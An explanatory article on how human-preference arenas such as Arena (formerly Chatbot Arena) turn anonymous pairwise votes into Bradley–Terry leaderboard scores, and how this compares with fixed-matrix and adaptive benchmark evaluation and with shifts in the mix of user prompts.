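# Human-preference arenas: comparing chatbots when users choose the prompts

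## What is a human-preference arena, and how do votes become a ranking?

A human-preference arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by users' votes. A user types a request, called a prompt, and two chatbots answer it without showing their names. The user then votes for the better answer. The website uses a large number of these votes to compute one score for each language model behind the chatbots, and publishes the scores as a leaderboard.

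The best-known platform is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. LMSYS, a research group with roots at UC Berkeley, opened it in April 2023. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes from one week, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B at the top. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the platform's statistical method.

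The project became a company in 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. The company sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, with annualized revenue of over $100 million. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

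### One battle, step by step

Each unit of data is a battle, which consists of one prompt, two anonymous answers and the user's vote. The user starts with an empty text box. Chiang and colleagues offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted a wide range of real requests and thought that free use of good models would attract users. Once the user submits a prompt, the platform draws two models, sends it to both and shows their answers side by side. A user who cannot decide yet can keep talking to the same two models.

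The user then votes for model A, model B, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. If the user continues the chat, the platform draws two new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

Arena voters choose the better of two answers instead of giving each a mark out of ten, because choosing requires no common scale. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that tens of thousands of strangers will never share one grading standard, so one person's seven may be another's nine.

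Anonymity matters because a voter who knows the models' names may vote for the brand. Chiang and colleagues therefore used keywords to remove conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. Arena still filters out votes where a model's identity has leaked. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

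The site has other modes besides the standard battle. In side-by-side mode, the user picks both models and sees their names. Those votes do not count towards the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In direct mode, the user chats with one chosen model. Since March 2026, however, Arena has turned 10% of direct chats into battles between two models, which it picks at random rather than letting the user choose. It has counted the votes from these battles since May 2026.

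Users, the platform and developers each control part of a battle. The user chooses the prompt and decides whether to vote. At most about an eighth of conversations on the site produce a vote, since there have been 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. The platform chooses the pair, usually giving each public model an equal chance of selection. Developers decide which models to submit. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer may also enter unreleased models under codenames, try several variants of the same model and receive the results privately. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it.

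### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins. That would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for its strength and predicts the chance of winning from the difference between two such numbers. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of models A and B, then

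$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. As the gap in strength widens, the stronger model's chance of winning approaches 1 without reaching it. The formula uses only the difference between their strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength changes no prediction. A score therefore measures how a model compares with the others on the list, not whether any of them is good.

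Strengths on this scale are small decimals, and Arena converts them to the scale familiar from chess ratings:

$$\text{Arena score} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\xi + \text{constant} \approx 173.7\,\xi + \text{constant}$$

The factor of 400 means that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. In Arena scores, written $R$, the same prediction reads

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

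For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so the leader should win about 64% of decisive votes and the weaker model about 36%. GPT-4-Turbo led Claude 2.1 by almost exactly this much on the December 2023 leaderboard, 1217 to 1118. A lead of 10 points, which can separate neighbours on a leaderboard, means winning about 51% of decisive votes.

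When LMSYS adopted the Bradley–Terry model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under that convention, the 64% is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. It equals the share of wins among decisive votes only when there are no ties.

The strengths themselves come from maximum likelihood, a standard method that looks for the values under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each vote that users actually cast. The computer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the strengths until the total can rise no further:

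$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{\text{votes}} \log P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

With only two models, if A wins 64 of 100 votes, the fit gives A a lead of 100 points. With many models, the fit has to account for all the pairs at once. It finds strengths for which each model's predicted number of wins, given the opponents it faced, equals its actual number. A model that won 60% of its battles against strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than one that won 60% against weak opponents. Arena also weights the votes so that pairs it shows often do not dominate the result.

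LMSYS did not start with this method. At launch it used the Elo system from chess, which goes through the votes one at a time and moves the two ratings after each. If A has rating $R_A$, was expected to score $E_A$ (its predicted chance of winning) and actually scored $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), the update is

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 32$, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points, and a win over an opponent 100 points stronger adds about 20. Recent games count for more than old ones. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most chatbots on the site were fixed programs, and the order of the votes carried no information about them.

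In practice the ratings moved around a lot. LMSYS first tried to steady them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results, which gave stable scores but error margins that were too wide. In its *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023, when it had over 130,000 votes, LMSYS announced that it was switching to a Bradley–Terry fit on the whole history at once. The two methods produced almost the same ranking, and the gain was mainly in stability and more accurate error margins. The change also has a theoretical justification, because the batch fit settles on the true strengths, provided that they exist, while the sequential scores never do (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*).

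The new method assumes that a model does not change over time, but a company can alter the model behind its public interface without notice. LMSYS responded by specifying the exact version where it could and listing versions separately.

### How certain a rank is

Arena's scores are estimates from a limited number of votes, and another batch of voters would have produced slightly different ones, so Arena publishes a confidence interval around each score. Chiang and colleagues considered two ways of computing it. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, refits the scores each time and measures how much they vary. The sandwich estimator is a formula that remains usable in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model does not describe the votes exactly. They chose the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. LMArena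 later released its ranking code, Arena-Rank, which also computes 95% intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap.

Suppose a new model has 1,000 decisive votes, all against equally strong opponents whose own scores are already well established. Its 95% interval extends roughly 22 points either side of its score. With 10,000 votes, this margin shrinks to about 7 points, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. These margins account only for random variation in the votes, not for unrepresentative voters or prompts.

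When intervals overlap, a single rank number suggests more precision than the data support. In November 2025 Arena began to publish two figures, a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is simply the model's position when all models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank the model could have, given everyone's intervals:

- Best rank: 1 plus the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end.
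- Worst rank: 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

(Arena's wording of the worst rank omits the word "other", but without that word each model would count itself.) Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Score | Confidence interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1490–1510 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1495 | 1485–1505 | 2 | 1–3 |
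| C | 1480 | 1472–1488 | 3 | 2–3 |
| D | 1450 | 1440–1460 | 4 | 4 |

The upper end of Model C's interval is 1488. Only A's interval lies entirely above that, so C's best rank is 2. The lower end of C's interval is 1472, and both A and B have upper ends above it, so C's worst rank is 3.

Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this test, A and C in the example are tied because both rank spreads include 2, even though A's entire interval is above C's. Comparing the scores and intervals directly is a better way to tell whether one particular model is ahead of another.

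### Models that never met

With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and a new model may go a long time without being compared with some of the others. It can still be ranked, because the formula links models through shared opponents. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, or at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if no user has ever compared the two. In points, a lead of 191 plus a lead of 120 makes 311. The errors also accumulate, so a comparison based only on shared opponents is less certain than either of the direct comparisons behind it.

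Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry worked on this kind of problem in a 1952 paper whose title, *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*, describes an arena well. In the design of experiments, a block is a group of trials that share the same conditions, such as one plot of land or one taster at one sitting. A complete block includes every treatment under study, which is often impractical. A taster, for example, cannot judge thirty sauces in an afternoon and still tell them apart. In an incomplete block, the taster tries only a few of them, and the statistician combines results from many tasters into a ranking.

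In an arena, each prompt and the user who wrote it form a block in which only two of the many models are compared. Both models get the same question and the same judge, so a hard question or a strict judge does not by itself favour either one. How the other models would have answered is unknown, and the Bradley–Terry model fills this gap by assuming that one number per model is enough to predict the result of any pairing. That assumption can fail. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores based on those results predict that A will usually beat C, but C may win their direct comparisons if it is strong where A is weak.

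LMSYS ran into the problem with two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version had left the site when OpenAI replaced it in June, so it had no votes against models that arrived later. The Bradley–Terry fit still put it well ahead of its replacement, at 1201 points against 1152, which predicts a win about 57% of the time. LMSYS thought users might really have preferred the older version, but the mix of prompts and voters might also have changed over the summer, or the missing match-ups might have distorted the comparison. The group brought the old version back and matched it directly against the new one. After 1,000 new votes, the old version's win rates against other models were holding up, though a sample that size has a margin of error of about 20 rating points either way.

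## How does an arena differ from testing every model on the same examples?

In most tests of language models, the evaluator chooses a list of examples, such as 1,000 school mathematics problems, runs every model on every example, and compares the average scores. This is called fixed-matrix evaluation. The models and examples are set in advance, and the evaluator can run any model on any example at any time.

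The results form a score matrix with one row per model and one column per example. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on example $j$, from 0 to 1, and there are $n$ examples, the model's overall score is the mean of its row:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_{ij}$$

Here is an invented matrix in which 1 means a correct answer.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Row mean |
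|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In an arena, users supply the examples, which changes how the evaluator can save effort. An evaluation can use human judges without being an arena. At WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, people score the competing systems' translations of a shared set of texts, so the evaluation is still a fixed matrix of systems and texts.

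### Finding the best model without filling the matrix

Testing every model on every example can be expensive. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi et al., 2024) puts the cost of running 153 models on AlpacaEval at almost $800. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Someone who only wants to find the best model does not need most of those results, because a few dozen questions are enough to rule out a weak model.

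Zhou and colleagues therefore used adaptive allocation, which means choosing each evaluation based on the results so far. They treated the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of pulls tries to find the slot machine with the highest average payout. Each model is a machine, and each evaluation is a pull.

Their simpler algorithm, UCB-E, adapts a method that Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck published in 2010. It gives each model an upper confidence bound, an optimistic guess at its row mean:

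$$B_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{a}{k_i}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the model's average so far, $k_i$ is the number of examples it has answered, and $a$ sets how much the algorithm explores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give every model an infinite bound, so that each gets at least one turn.
2. Pick the model with the highest bound.
3. Run it on a random example that it has not yet answered.
4. Update its average and its bound, and return to step 2.
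5. When the budget runs out, name the model with the highest average.

With $a = 1$, the value Zhou and colleagues used, a model that averages 0.70 after 100 examples has a bound of 0.80. Another that averages 0.60 after four examples has a bound of 1.10, so UCB-E tests it next. If it keeps averaging 0.60, its bound falls below 0.80 after 26 examples, and UCB-E goes back to the stronger model. UCB-E quickly stops testing bad models, so most of the budget goes to those near the top.

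How hard the search is depends on how many models come close to the best one. If the best model's row mean is $\mu^*$, the hardness measure is

$$H_1 = \sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{1}{(\mu^* - \mu_i)^2}$$

where the sum covers every model except the best. A rival 10 percentage points behind adds 100 to $H_1$, while a rival one point behind adds 10,000. With $m$ models and a budget of $T$ evaluations, UCB-E comes with the guarantee

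$$P(\text{finds the best}) \geq 1 - 2Tm\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{T-m}{18H_1}\right)$$

The guarantee also requires a value of $a$ that depends on $H_1$, which the evaluator cannot know before the test. Under the guarantee, the chance of failure eventually falls exponentially with the budget, but the bound is very loose. On all six datasets that Zhou and colleagues used, its right-hand side is below zero even when the budget covers the whole matrix, so the support for UCB-E comes from experiments.

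### Predicting the missing scores

UCB-E treats the models as unrelated and picks examples at random. In practice, strong models tend to succeed on the same questions, and a model that solves one algebra problem will probably solve a similar one. The second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, uses these patterns to predict the empty cells. LRF stands for low-rank factorization, which approximates a large matrix as the product of two much smaller ones:

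$$S \approx UV^{\top}$$

The matrix $U$ holds a few numbers for each model, and $V$ holds a few for each example. Zhou and colleagues found that one number each, or rank 1, worked best. Suppose model A scores 0.8 on one example and 0.4 on another, and model B scores 0.6 on the first. In a rank-1 matrix, the ratio between the scores on two examples is the same for every model, so the prediction for B on the second example is 0.3. If a matrix of $m$ models and $n$ examples had exactly this structure, $m + n - 1$ suitably placed cells would be enough to recover the rest. For 153 models and 805 examples, that is 957 of the 123,165 cells.

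Real matrices fit the pattern only roughly, so UCB-E-LRF also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It starts with the scores for a random 5% of the matrix. It then fits 64 factorizations, each leaving out a random subset of the known scores, and measures how much their predictions for each cell vary. To get an upper bound for each model, it averages the model's real and predicted scores and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It then runs the model with the highest bound on the example where the prediction is least certain. The method therefore requires an evaluator who can choose both the model and the example.

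Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on six matrices they had already filled, revealing a cell only when an algorithm selected it. Some rows were different models, and others were one model with different prompts or settings. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Dataset | Rows × examples | $H_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 154 × 805 | 966 |
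| AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 × 805 | 4,462 |
| PIQA, models and settings | 103 × 1,000 | 10,273 |
| GSM8K, models and settings | 122 × 1,000 | 20,562 |
| PIQA, prompts | 177 × 1,546 | 66,284 |
| GSM8K, prompts | 205 × 784 | 107,445 |

The researchers ran 50 trials on each dataset and measured precision, the share of trials in which an algorithm picked the best row or one practically tied with it. On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, both algorithms reached a precision of 1 after filling 8% of the matrix, or about 9,900 cells. Three baselines that chose cells without using earlier results had to fill 80–90% of it.

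The harder datasets required more of the matrix, over 20% at the top of the range. UCB-E needed slightly less of the matrix on the easy datasets. On the two sets of prompts, where many rows were nearly equal, UCB-E-LRF saved about another 10% of the matrix.

### Correcting the predictions

These algorithms now serve mainly as a starting point for newer ones. UCB-E-LRF averages predicted scores together with real ones, so if the factorization overestimates a model's scores, the model's estimated mean is too high. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) corrects this bias with PULSE, an algorithm released in May 2026.

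Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model has answered 20 of them, 12 correctly. The factorization predicts 0.7 for each of the other 80, which gives an estimated row mean of (12 + 56)/100, or 0.68. In fact the model would get only 40 of those 80 right, so its true mean is 0.52. PULSE draws one of the 80 at random, compares the real score with the prediction and multiplies the error by 80, because that one question stands in for all 80. A correct answer adds 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the total, and a wrong one subtracts 0.7 × 80 = 56. The two outcomes are equally likely here, so the average correction is −16, which brings the estimate to exactly 0.52. In general, the estimate is

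$$\hat{\theta}_i = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{answered}} S_{ij} + \lambda\sum_{\text{unanswered}} \hat{S}_{ij} + \frac{S_{ij^*} - \lambda\hat{S}_{ij^*}}{\pi}\right]$$

where $\hat{S}_{ij}$ is a predicted score, $j^*$ is the newly drawn question and $\pi$ is the probability of drawing it, 1/80 in the example. A single correction is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from many draws. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of predictions that have been poor so far.

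Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on large sets of recent models and on subsets of 1,000 in which they fixed the gap between the top two. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to identify the best model in 95% of runs. Some of that reduction comes from what PULSE, unlike UCB-E, had learned about each question from the scores of older models.

A version without the correction did worst in every test, so using raw predictions was worse than using no predictions. Unlike UCB-E-LRF, that version drew its examples at random, much like a simplified variant that Zhou and colleagues found did worse than the full UCB-E-LRF on their hardest dataset. The experiment shows that uncorrected predictions can misdirect the search, but it does not measure PULSE's lead over UCB-E-LRF.

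### What an arena gives up

Zhou and colleagues pointed out that their algorithms do not apply to Chatbot Arena, where users specify each example and the evaluator can choose only which pair of models to compare on it. They left this setting to future work.

If the results of four battles are laid out like the matrix above, they look like this:

| | User 1's prompt | User 2's prompt | User 3's prompt | User 4's prompt |
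|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | won | – | lost | tied |
| Model B | lost | won | – | tied |
| Model C | – | lost | won | – |

Each prompt's column will only ever hold one comparison. With 20 models there are 190 possible pairs, so a vote reveals one of 190 possible comparisons on that prompt. The two filled cells don't contain individual scores, because the vote records only which answer was better. Low-rank completion has nothing to link one column to another, so an arena needs some other way to carry information between prompts.

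The platform also cannot choose informative examples. A question that every model gets right doesn't help identify the best one. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, worked out how often an evaluator should draw each question when estimating one model's accuracy. In the idealized case where the model's chance $p$ of answering each question correctly is known, the best rate is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question with a 50% chance should then be drawn about five times as often as one with a 99% chance.

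Their practical method estimates these chances from older models' results, and it matched the precision of uniform random sampling with as little as a fifth of the queries. They contrast this freedom with a stream in "nature's order", where items arrive one at a time and the evaluator cannot return to one after skipping it. An arena's prompts arrive in much the same way.

This loss varies from case to case. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared several rules for choosing questions from a fixed set and found that uniform random sampling sometimes beat the more adaptive rules. Choosing questions by predicted difficulty helps only when the predictions are good.

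When every model gets the same questions, an evaluator can also test a new model on them and compare it with results from years before. In an arena, a new model starts with no votes and collects them on later prompts from later users. The platform can rerun saved prompts, but the people who wrote them are no longer there to vote on the responses.

Finally, an evaluator who fills every cell of a fixed matrix knows exactly which model has the highest average on those examples. The uncertainty also falls faster near the end. With 90% of a row filled at random, the standard error of its mean (the typical size of the random error in that estimate) is about a third of what the same number of draws from an endless supply would give. An arena's supply of prompts is endless, so the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes.

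This last advantage matters less to someone who cares about a model's general ability. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger, unseen population. On that view, even a full matrix leaves sampling error, because another set of equally good questions would have given different averages. The fixed matrix still has the advantage that every model is tested on the same sample.

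### What shared examples are worth

Suppose model A gets 70% of 1,000 examples right and model B gets 72% of the same examples. Their results differ on 60 examples, with only B right on 40 and only A right on 20. How certain is B's two-point lead?

If the models had answered separate samples of 1,000 examples each, the variances of the two averages would add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.72 \times 0.28}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

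The standard error is about 2.0 points, as large as the lead itself. One sample might simply have been easier. On shared examples, Miller's paired formula uses the difference between the two scores on each example, which is 0 wherever the models agree. For right-or-wrong answers it becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.008$$

The standard error is now about 0.8 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, compared with −2 to 6 for separate samples. Separate samples would need almost 7,000 examples per model to give the same precision.

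A disagreement rate of 6% is unusually low, as expected for two versions of the same model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) made paired comparisons across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error was about the same as that of one model's score alone. In the example, that would be 1.45 points, which would leave B's lead uncertain. Pairing would still halve the number of examples needed, a more typical gain than the sevenfold one above.

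A fixed test can reduce the noise further by asking each model the same question several times and averaging the results. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2–4 points with both pairing and averaging. In a battle, the user normally sees one answer from each model and votes once.

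An arena battle gives a paired comparison of only two models, which answer the same prompt and are judged by the same user. If model A faces B on some users' prompts and C on other users' prompts, the comparison of B with C relies on different prompts and voters for each.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if three models are about equally strong, comparing two of them through the third takes four times as many votes as comparing them directly with the same precision. Suppose 1,000 users compare B with C directly. If they instead split their votes evenly between A against B and A against C, each half gives a result with twice the variance, and combining the two results to compare B with C doubles the variance again. In a fixed matrix, running A, B and C on the same examples gives a paired comparison for all three pairs.

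Wang notes that a model's arena score combines its head-to-head results against a particular rival with its results against all other models. Two similar models may differ very consistently from each other, but a single error bar per model cannot show this.

### Choosing both the models and the samples

Some methods collect votes between pairs of answers, as an arena does, but let the evaluator control the examples. The evaluator chooses two models and one prompt from a fixed list, then asks a judge which answer is better. Because every comparison takes money or a person's time, the evaluator can collect only a limited number and must decide which ones to make.

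Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *UNICBE*, tested this on AlpacaEval, usually with 15 models at a time. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and with 805 prompts that makes 84,525 possible comparisons, of which they bought at most about 8,000. Before each one, their method multiplies several weights:

- One weight halves each time a pair has already met, and also each time either model has already answered that prompt. This spreads comparisons evenly over pairs and prompts.
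- Another is higher for pairs whose win rate is still uncertain.
- A third favours models with few comparisons so far, which helps a new model catch up.

UNICBE then selects the comparison with the highest combined weight. It needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random selection to reach a correlation above 0.995 with the scores from the full set. When Yuan and colleagues added a new model after every 2,000 comparisons, the reduction exceeded 50%. Most of the judges were language models. The only human votes came from MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark with six models, where UNICBE also did better but the results fluctuated more.

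In the UNICBE paper's measurements, the prompt was a much larger source of error than the opponent. The paper scaled the models' scores to average 1 and checked how far a score moved when it was based on only part of the data. Scores based on a single prompt differed from the full result by more than 0.25 on average, while scores based on a single opponent differed by about 0.05. An arena platform controls only the opponent. Every prompt is new, so the platform can't use the part of UNICBE that spreads models evenly over prompts.

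Adaptive allocation on a fixed list can also work with human judges. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) replayed 290,000 human evaluations from WMT's 2023–2025 competitions. After every system had been evaluated on five texts, they chose the next system with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so the leader was twice as likely to be chosen as the runner-up. They measured agreement with the full ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and mistakes near the top count most. Averaged over all evaluation budgets, agreement rose from 0.924 with equal allocation to 0.951. WMT adopted this kind of sampling for its live human evaluation in 2026.

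Uneven allocation can also distort the averages. When Zouhar's team served the easiest texts first, agreement under the same rule dropped to 0.849, because systems with few evaluations had seen only easy texts. Fitting each score as the sum of the system's quality and the text's difficulty recovered part of the loss, bringing agreement to 0.903. This works because several systems translated the same text, so the fit can separate a hard text from a bad system. Zouhar and Kocmi's *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on a tool for running such evaluations, also warns of selection bias and suggests inverse-probability weighting as one correction.

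### What an arena gains

An arena gives up this control but gets fresh prompts. AlpacaEval's 805 questions are public and do not change, so developers can tune a model to them, and the questions may end up in its training data. A user's new prompt was not a test item when the developer trained the model, although people do ask many similar things. The prompts also reflect what users currently want from chatbots, without anyone having to write a new benchmark.

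In an arena, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and so knows what the prompt was for. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a letter knows who will read it and which details must stay. An annotator or LLM judge sees only the written request and has to guess the rest. LLM judges can also favour their own answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the clear winner on AlpacaEval when it was also the judge, so Zhou and colleagues removed the model from one of their datasets.

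The studies above measure only the efficiency of the evaluation, so it is hard to say how these gains compare with the lost precision. Users who know what they wanted may also not know whether the answer is right. For example, a user who asks about an unfamiliar medical condition can tell which explanation is clearer, but may not notice that it is wrong.

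## What does the ranking measure when users write the prompts?

Test designers decide how many questions in a fixed test are about programming and how many are about poetry. In an arena, users unintentionally determine this mix by asking for whatever they want that day. Two arenas with the same models and equally careful voters could rank the models differently because one attracts more programmers.

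### An average over prompts

A ranking's target is the quantity that its makers want to estimate, including the population of prompts and voters that it averages over. For two models, A and B, it starts from the average chance that A wins:

$$\theta_{AB} = \sum_{x} w(x)\,p_{AB}(x)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the share of battles in which users send prompt $x$, and $p_{AB}(x)$ is the chance that a user who sends it prefers A's answer to B's. Common requests therefore count for more than rare ones. Chiang and colleagues defined each pair's win probability as the expected vote when that pair appears, without mentioning prompts explicitly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts in the definition, assumes that they all come from one fixed population, and gives each pair of models equal weight.

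The target scores are then the Bradley–Terry scores whose predictions match each model's true average against the rest of the list:

$$\sum_{B \neq A} \theta_{AB} = \sum_{B \neq A} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Mixing different kinds of prompts can still make the predictions for individual pairs wrong. Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally good on easy prompts, which make up half of the total. On the other half, A beats B at odds of 10 to 1, B beats C at 10 to 1, and A beats C at 100 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model fits each half perfectly. Over all prompts, A beats B about 70% of the time and B beats C equally often, so the formula predicts that A beats C 85% of the time. The true figure is about 75%. Statisticians call this misspecification, because no single score per model can reproduce the true win probabilities, and the target scores are only the best compromise.

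### How the mix decides the order

Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts but on only 45% of all other prompts. If 20% of prompts are about coding, A's average is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50, and the two models tie. Other mixes give other results, although neither model has changed:

| Share of coding prompts | A's average win rate | A's lead in Arena scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | −35 |
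| 10% | 47.5% | −17 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 55% | +35 |
| 100% | 70% | +147 |

More votes bring the estimate closer to the average for the current mix of prompts, but they don't change the mix. With 20% coding prompts, a million votes between A and B would put the 95% interval for their rating difference within one point of zero. The models would still differ by 147 points on code, so they wouldn't be interchangeable for a programmer.

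On the real site, the mix of prompts also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% to almost 16% by December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6% by January 2025. New sources of prompts, such as the direct chats that Arena now turns into battles, can shift the mix again, and voters' standards may also change.

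When the mix of prompts changes over time, a model's departure from the site can distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models on two types of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. Most early battles used the first task, and most later ones used the second. When D left halfway through, the Bradley–Terry fit ranked the models in a different order than when all four stayed, because D's record covered only the early prompts. The researchers invented the win probabilities, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how much it affects Arena's leaderboard.

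### What users send

Chiang and colleagues gave the first detailed description of the prompts. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped prompts with similar numbers, and had GPT-4-Turbo name the groups. The 600 resulting topics included poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest made up only about 1% of the prompts.

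The results depended heavily on the topic. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4's answers against those of Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. GPT-4's win rate was 97% on programming games in Python, 73% on database queries, 67% on poetry and 53% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the order of topics with similar win rates means little, but the difference between games and films is far too large to be chance. GPT-4-Turbo may have favoured GPT-4 because the two models are closely related, which would raise GPT-4's win rates overall but would not easily explain the differences between topics.

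LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives a newer breakdown, based on votes from mid-2025. One prompt can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37% |
| Coding | 26% |
| Instruction following | 21% |
| Multi-turn | 18% |
| Long query | 13% |
| Creative writing | 12% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

With 26% coding prompts, model A in the example above would lead B by about 10 points.

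A language model assigns some of these labels, including the one for instruction following, and its errors can look like changes in what users want. The share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell sharply in 2025, mainly because LMArena had replaced the labelling model with a stricter one. On LMArena's test set, the two models' error rates imply that the old one applied this label about twice as often as the new one.

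Many prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues analyzed 197,217 single-turn prompts that the arena had sent to models from Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and whose researchers led the study. Between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates cut the monthly total by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

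Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers a slightly earlier period. It examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day. Arena counted two prompts as duplicates at a similarity of 0.7 or more, on a scale where 1 means practically identical, while Singh and colleagues required more than 0.95 and used a different model to measure similarity. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable, but in both, most prompts are new and a substantial minority are not.

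Some kinds of prompts are repeated more than others. Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of Arena's data, and Arena removes the duplicates among them before it calculates the ranking. Some users send the same question several times in a row to see how different models handle it. Others test models with questions known to be hard for them, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". These questions became especially common in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. A new model may therefore collect its first votes on an unusual mix of prompts, when public interest in its score is highest.

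### Harder prompts and expert users

If easy prompts hide the differences between models, one remedy is to rank models on difficult ones. LMSYS did this in May 2024 by creating a Hard Prompts category. A language model checked each prompt against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving, and the category included prompts that met at least six. About 20% of a million prompts qualified, according to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024).

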